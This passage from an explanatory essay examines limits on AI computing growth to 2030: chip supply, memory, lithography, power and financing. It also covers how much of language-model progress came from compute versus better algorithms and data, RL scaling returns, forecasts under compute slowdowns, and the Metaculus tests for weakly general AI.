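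But average performance per dollar rose an unusually large 91% in 2025 as buyers switched to Blackwell, so the amount of computing sold about tripled. If performance per dollar returned to its longer-run growth of about 30% a year, spending would have to multiply by 1.9 each year for computing sales to keep multiplying by 2.5.

### Why training runs cannot keep outgrowing supply

While training compute grows fivefold a year and supply 2.5-fold, the largest run takes twice as large a share of the world's computing each year. This can continue for some time, because the share is still tiny. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they could perform in a year

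1.6 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 1/400 of the supply of AI computing. If the largest run's share doubled every year, it would reach the whole supply in eight to nine years.

A developer would run out much earlier, because it must share the supply with other companies and use many of its own chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of it. The rest ran other companies' models and services, such as the systems that choose Instagram posts and advertisements.

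OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. If both leaders grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined share of 20%, they would have about 80% of the world's total within five years. Growth in the world total has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it stayed at that rate while the leaders grew at OpenAI's, their share would reach 100% in under four years.

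After that, their computing could grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year. A company could still enlarge its training runs by moving chips from other work, but only until training uses all its chips.

### How long new supply takes

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% that year.

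Money alone could not fix the shortage quickly. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
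| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The capacity available in 2026 therefore depended mostly on decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had been cautious, and in March 2026 SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that it had signed too few contracts and would have to turn to less reliable suppliers. Anthropic soon agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent a competitor's entire Colossus 1 site, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more capacity but did not increase the world's supply.

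Some builders are much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, and a typical gigawatt site now takes about two years. When Epoch AI compiled the lead times, it expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. It has since moved its estimate to January 2028, though its June 2026 listing showed no working capacity at the site.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the process that mounts the memory stacks and processor dies close together on a shared base. In 2024 Epoch AI identified HBM supply and packaging capacity as tighter limits on chip production than the supply of processor dies.

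By 2026 memory seems to have become the more serious of the two. Alderson reports in the blog post *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of DDR5, an ordinary kind of computer memory, rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 in December. The same manufacturers make DDR5 and HBM and can move production from one to the other, so the DDR5 price is an indirect sign of HBM scarcity. Dylan Patel likewise expected an "enormous incoming memory crunch". Alderson thinks that most delayed data centres are waiting for power, chips, memory or construction workers, and that investors have not lost interest.

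Memory makers need factories much like those for processors. If lead times are also similar, machines ordered in late 2025 would start adding to memory output in late 2027, and new factories would do so around 2030.

Production has kept rising despite the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Such a large increase in three months suggests that packaging was not limiting Broadcom's production, at least in that quarter.

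### Wafers and lithography machines

More computing also takes more silicon. The B200 is 2.25 times as fast as the H100 at equal precision, but it has twice as many large dies, so nearly all of the gain came from using more wafer area. Unless later designs get much more speed from the same area, the number of advanced wafers used for AI will have to grow almost as fast as the amount of computing power sold.

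Limited chip manufacturing capacity held back some buyers more than others in 2025 and 2026. Dylan Patel says that Nvidia reserved capacity at TSMC early and that Google was short of it. Broadcom's later shipments suggest that the shortage eased or that Google found a way around it. Manufacturers can give AI companies wafers that would otherwise go into phones and other products. This is quicker than building a factory, but it works only until little of the capacity used for those products is left to shift.

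ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver new equipment, and a manufacturer then needs time to install it and raise the share of working chips. An upgrade therefore takes about two years. Dylan Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030, when few wafers may be left to divert from other products to AI.

### Electric power

Epoch AI's 2024 projection named power as the constraint likely to bind first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts, and considered a run 5,000 times as large, or 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. More efficient chips would cut the power needed per FLOP by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3, or 24 in all. The run would then need

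27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

The projection allowed for about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United States by 2030. The company with the largest share could devote about 8 gigawatts to a single training run.

The industry seems to have passed 30 gigawatts about four years early. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which summarises a Stanford University report, puts the power capacity of AI data centres worldwide at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. About 72% of AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States, which suggests roughly 21 gigawatts there. Dylan Patel expected about 20 gigawatts more in 2026. These figures are the power sites could draw at full load, so actual consumption would be lower.

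So far, power has affected where and when companies can open sites more than how much they can build in total. Dylan Patel thinks expanding the power supply in the United States will not be a problem. Companies have planned ahead. For example, part of Google's roughly $180 billion of capital spending in 2026 pays for deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI estimated that adding large amounts of gas or solar power would take three to five years.

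Continued growth would still strain the electricity supply. The power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant, so the power needed for new chips should grow 1.7 times a year, along with spending. From 20 gigawatts in 2026, the power added for chips in the United States would rise to 34 gigawatts in 2027, 58 in 2028 and 98 in 2029, for a four-year total of 210 gigawatts. The country's power stations have a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts.

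### Finance and revenue

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. They spent $156 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026 and were on trend for $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June forecast that this spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

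Smaller companies already depend on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of that debt is for Google TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the debt from the lease payments.

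Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it is without this protection and is repaid last. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. The deal shows that investors will lend very large sums, but mostly with the backing of suppliers that profit from the same project. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a customer and owe the lenders money at the same time.

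The Information, a technology news site, presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts by 2030, for a total of about $7 trillion.

Whether revenue can support such sums is less certain. A gigawatt of AI computing rents for roughly $10 billion a year, according to Dylan Patel. It costs $50 billion to build, so the rent covers the building cost in about five years, before electricity and interest. At that rate, the 20 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026 have to earn about $200 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Together they make about a third of the $200 billion, though other customers also rent computing and the owners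 use some of it themselves.

Revenue has grown much faster than spending. Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold in the five months to May. In the third quarter the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing, or about $40 billion a year, less than the revenue it had already reached in May. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) reports that revenue at Google's cloud business was $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 63% from a year earlier, and that signed orders reached $460 billion. Some of those orders depend on AI developers continuing to grow.

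Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that, at constant prices, the number of tokens users want grows about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is based on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and many of those tokens may come from small, cheap models.

The greatest difficulty is sustaining the growth in spending. Worldwide AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If it grew by a factor of 1.7 each year, it would reach about $4.9 trillion in 2029, or between 4 and 5% of today's output. Revenue would have to grow on a similar scale, which probably requires AI to speed up the economy as a whole.

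### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's later essay on lead times is more cautious about growth than the organization's 2024 projection of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by 2030. The essay argues that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year of delay, and that investors will wait to see the returns on one increase before paying for the next. OpenAI then had about $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but the essay projects that longer lead times will delay this to about 2035.

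Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the total delay would reach five years only if the individual delays accumulate. The effect could also be half as large, according to the essay. Spending has not slowed since then. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

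The two forecasts can both be right, because the essay covers all the computing power a developer owns or rents, while the projection covers a single training run. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting nine months would need about 11 million H100-equivalents. That is three times the planned size of Hyperion, so the developer would probably have to link several sites. At late-2025 prices, the chips alone would cost about $120 billion, well below what the five big companies spend in a year.

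Forecasts of the total supply have tended to be too low. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that it would grow about tenfold by December 2027, to roughly 100 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will be about 136 million by then. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* projects about 200 million for the end of 2028, but it starts from 20 million in August 2026, and the industry had already reached that total by the end of 2025. Starting the same trend from the earlier date gives about 340 million.

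Even a sharp slowdown would probably leave enough chips for the 2030 run. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, and spending then stayed flat while price-performance improved by 30% a year, companies would have bought about 225 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The run would need 5% of them.

The following years would be much harder. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, then need about 55 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and 275 million in 2031. If spending stayed flat, 275 million would be most of the world's AI chips.

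## How much of AI progress came from more computing

How much a chip shortage after 2030 would slow AI depends on how much of AI's past progress came from more computing. By the best-known estimate, more computing accounts for about three fifths of the improvement in language models, and better methods account for the rest. The split is uncertain, partly because some methods help only in large training runs and because researchers need GPUs to find better methods.

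### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^a

Here L is the prediction error on unfamiliar text, C is the training compute, and C₀ and a are constants fitted to measurements. The exponent a, which determines how quickly the error falls, was about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%.

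DeepMind's formula of 2022 treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately. With the symbols changed slightly from the version in Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, it is

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly.

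Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. OpenAI's researchers had favoured larger models. DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

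The gains also look smaller when the floor E is counted as part of the error. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated from their own experiments a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093 for the error above it. With these values, ten times the compute would remove 19% of the error above the floor, but a model's total error of 2.4 would fall only 4%, to 2.3.

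### From prediction error to ability

The error L is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At an error of 2.0, the typical p is e^−2.0, about 13.5%. Lowering the error by 11% raises the typical p to 16.9%.

That is a modest gain on one token, but many tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only 8% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, that rises to 61%.

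The formula does not show which abilities a larger model will have, because L is an average over a huge collection of text. Very few of the tokens are answers to multiplication problems, for example, so a model could learn to multiply with almost no effect on L. L could also improve because the model had learned more place names.

To connect computing with ability, researchers have to fit a second curve to test scores. Mertens and colleagues use an S-shaped curve in which ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scores 5% would rise to about 10%, one that scores 50% to 69%, and one that scores 95% to 98%. The same increase in computing can therefore look like a large advance on one test and almost none on another. Researchers can't fit such a curve for an ability that no model has shown yet.

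### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. If a method halves the requirement, a developer has, in effect, twice as much compute. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by all such gains.

According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a 2013 comparison found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. For image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have produced an improvement of about 11-fold over the same period.

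The usual estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems. They found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given error about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is a little over four orders of magnitude, while training compute grew by about seven over roughly the same period. Measured in orders of magnitude, more computing thus supplied about 62% of the growth in effective compute.

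*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by one of the researchers behind that estimate, warns against trusting it too much. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The statistical model also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Because of this, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his later estimates.

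A simpler approach is to pick a test score and track the least training compute needed to reach it over time, but the results then depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

The essay's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Better methods would then contribute more to growth than computing does. With training compute growing fivefold a year, computing accounts for 59% of the growth if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 41% if it improves tenfold.

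Several other estimates come out near threefold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model that achieves a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they included only freely downloadable models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a gain of about threefold a year remained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. This makes models cheaper to use, but someone still has to train the larger model first.

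### Methods that help only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gave a total of 21.7-fold. When the researchers tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements overlapped.

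They then compared transformers of different sizes with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. If the old method's error above the floor is proportional to C^−a, and the new method's to C^−b with b larger than a, the gain from switching is

gain = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

The transformer's advantage therefore keeps growing with compute. The researchers estimate that it becomes about 2.2 times as large with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach.

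Switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training an estimated 352 times more efficient, when extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model. Dividing compute between parameters and data as DeepMind recommended multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and the other changes counted multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the first two changes, whose value depends on how much compute is used.

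For a very small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only about a 20-fold increase in computing power, less than the 32-fold increase that Moore's law would have delivered. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mostly benefited developers with a lot of computing power, and that a limit on computing would slow algorithmic progress too.

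However, the experiments were very small. Epoch AI noted of an earlier version of the paper that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the size of the gain was sensitive to the exponents.

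Because of scale-dependence, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. If developers kept training the same improved transformer with ever more compute and invented nothing, their efficiency would rise 63% a year relative to the LSTM but wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Some of what earlier studies counted as a steady flow of inventions may therefore have been a single invention used at increasing scale.

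### The contribution of better data

Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, combined training recipes with text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest collection used a trained filter to select useful text from the whole web.

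With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, the newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Improving both together raised efficiency about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The authors doubt that data quality matters as much for large models as for small ones, because large models have more capacity to spare and can learn from almost any text. They also think that compute savings understate the value of better training methods, since many changes were meant to keep very large training runs stable. If they are right, better methods helped mainly by letting developers use more GPUs.

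### The study of "secret sauce"

Mertens and colleagues tested whether leading companies have an advantage from methods they keep to themselves. They collected scores for 809 language models, released from October 2022 to March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split the differences in scores into four parts: training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and factors specific to each model.

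Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Even within one company, the compute efficiency of models could differ by a factor of about 40. But the compute used for the best model in the data grew about 5,000-fold, far more than any of these factors. The study attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

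The frontier comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The table shows each part's contribution as a change in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

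The result depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that works out to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run, and looks too high. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much, computing would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the puzzling penalty for GPT-4.5 would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Computing would still be the largest part by far, and it remained so when the researchers left out all the models whose compute estimates came from that source.

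They found that compute made less difference among large models. For the 61 largest models from the main developers, ten times the compute raised the logarithm of the odds by only 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. By the study's conversion, shared progress among these models was equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute, instead of 7.5-fold. These estimates are noisy because they come from only 61 models, but they fit Gundlach and colleagues' finding that better methods help more at large scale.

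Away from the frontier, methods mattered more. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold. Some of this saving may reflect only how compute is counted, because a small model trained on text generated by a larger one counts as efficient even though the larger one used a great deal of compute.

The study left out reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Its results therefore describe the period when developers improved models mostly by making them larger, and may not apply to later models.

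### Experiments also need GPUs

Even an exact division of AI progress between computing and methods would understate the role of GPUs, because researchers use GPUs to find the methods. Scaling laws include only the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a company also uses GPUs to test ideas at several model sizes, generate training data and train models it never releases.

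In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of the computing budget for research and development goes to final training runs. They used earlier estimates for OpenAI. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the budgets both companies disclosed when they went public, and calculated the cost of the final runs from the size of the released models.

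| Company | R&D computing budget | Share for final runs | Share for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. The figures also exclude computing used to serve customers.

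A company can avoid some of this cost by learning from the leaders, which may explain MiniMax's higher share for final runs. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

Small experiments need less computing but can mislead. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can also hide the value of a good idea. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is modest at very small sizes, so a laboratory with few GPUs could overlook a similar invention.

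A laboratory that found a threefold improvement by running thousands of experiments got it partly from computing, even though the statistics count it as an improvement in method. This makes it hard to say what would have happened with better ideas and the same number of GPUs.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI tested the idea of just adding GPUs most directly with GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the result disappointing and took it as evidence that scaling had stopped working.

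*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* checked this against eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, too short a time for methods to improve much, so they show what extra compute achieves by itself. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as the extended trend predicted, so more compute had helped about as much as it should have, though people had expected a larger gain.

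GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although it very likely used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. Most earlier models had used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

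In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, while the new methods could match it with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time than it had with competitors close behind. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, the GPT-5 series used the same base model as GPT-4o, and all the gains in OpenAI's main models for 18 months had come from post-training.

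A better model does not always need a larger final training run. But OpenAI's total computing budget for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The company was still adding GPUs and using more of them to develop new methods.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not stay a small part of the total for long. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. If these were Nvidia's Blackwell chips running at 40% utilisation, the run used about 7 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably used around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or ten times GPT-4's total.

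The prediction therefore seems to have been right, though GPU utilisation could have been much lower. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which GPUs spend most of their time generating text. If the whole run had averaged 10%, GPT-6 Astra would have used about as much compute as GPT-4.5. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs.

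### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can use extra computing on a reasoning model either to do more reinforcement learning during training or to let the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning for each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) and found that reinforcement learning gives much poorer returns.

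His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, as computing grows about a hundredfold. Letting the model reason longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% over an increase of about that size.

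Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times the training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as reasoning for the same gain, so matching one of those steps would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

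The early gains needed little extra compute because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute had matched its pretraining compute by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump before gains that needed little extra compute ran out, after which progress would depend on longer reasoning.

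A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Ord also thinks longer reasoning gives a model more time rather than more intelligence.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to reason at greater length. It objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. The slope also depends on the reinforcement learning method. In one study, at much smaller scales, a newer method's slope was more than twice as steep as an older one's. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, and his factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000.

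Epoch AI's other objection is that any given ability soon gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which agrees with *The Price of Progress*. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

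Both can be right about costs. *The Price of Progress* also found that the price of running each test on current models had stayed level or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. People therefore pay much less for last year's ability, but not for the best current model. Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning has held up less well. In September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* still credited reinforcement learning with much of the progress of the last two years, though it did not separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale.

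### What a slowdown in computing would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach certain abilities if computing grew more slowly. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

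In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−m) × E^n

Here E is the compute used for experiments, and m and n are positive constants. Because m is positive, each percentage improvement takes more experimental compute than the last. A can keep growing at a steady rate only if E also grows, and A's growth rate settles at n/m times E's. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's computing, slower growth in computing slows the growth of both parts of effective compute by the same proportion. The time horizon has so far grown at a steady rate alongside computing, so the researchers infer that halving the growth rate of computing would halve that of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

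They tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because methods vary little within each family. Ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which computing keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and then slows. AI would first succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and 80% of the time seven years later than on that trend. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If returns also diminish, as they appear to for the largest models, even week-long tasks would be delayed by about seven years instead of two.

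According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI still planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. Since the forecast puts the slowdown around 2028, this plan neither confirms nor refutes the forecast.

The forecast's most important assumption is that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows. In a variant that also counts human researchers, halving the growth of computing slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding people at the recent rate makes little difference. AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference. If they could find large improvements with few experiments, progress might continue or even speed up without more GPUs.

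Such improvements are most likely to come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a suggestion that automated researchers could test new selections of training text much as people have done, but faster. Epoch AI points out that models improved between 2025 and 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks improved data explain this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. Epoch AI still expects a shortage of computing to limit automated research, and puts the chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

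*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then invent much better algorithms quickly, but most of the improvement would not appear until developers got more GPUs.

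## Whether weak AI has been reached

By most definitions, weak AI already exists, so a slowdown in computing cannot delay it. The exception is weakly general AI, because no single system has been shown to pass all of the fixed tests for it.

AI reached the standard for narrow AI decades ago, since a system needs only one useful skill to qualify. Deep Blue qualified in 1997 by playing chess, as did early programs that sorted post by reading handwritten addresses. Current models do so many kinds of task that "narrow" no longer describes them well.

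Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful for studying the mind, which he never doubted. The term later came to mean a machine that simulates thought without having a mind, and language models can clearly simulate thought. People still dispute whether any machine also has a mind. Test scores cannot settle that dispute, because Searle argued that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding them.

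### The four tests for weakly general AI

The Metaculus question dates from 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college-educated person should be able to pass. A single system has to:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass as human
- answer at least 90% of a difficult set of Winograd questions, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to
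- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified, so four specialised programs sold as one product would not count. It should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game.

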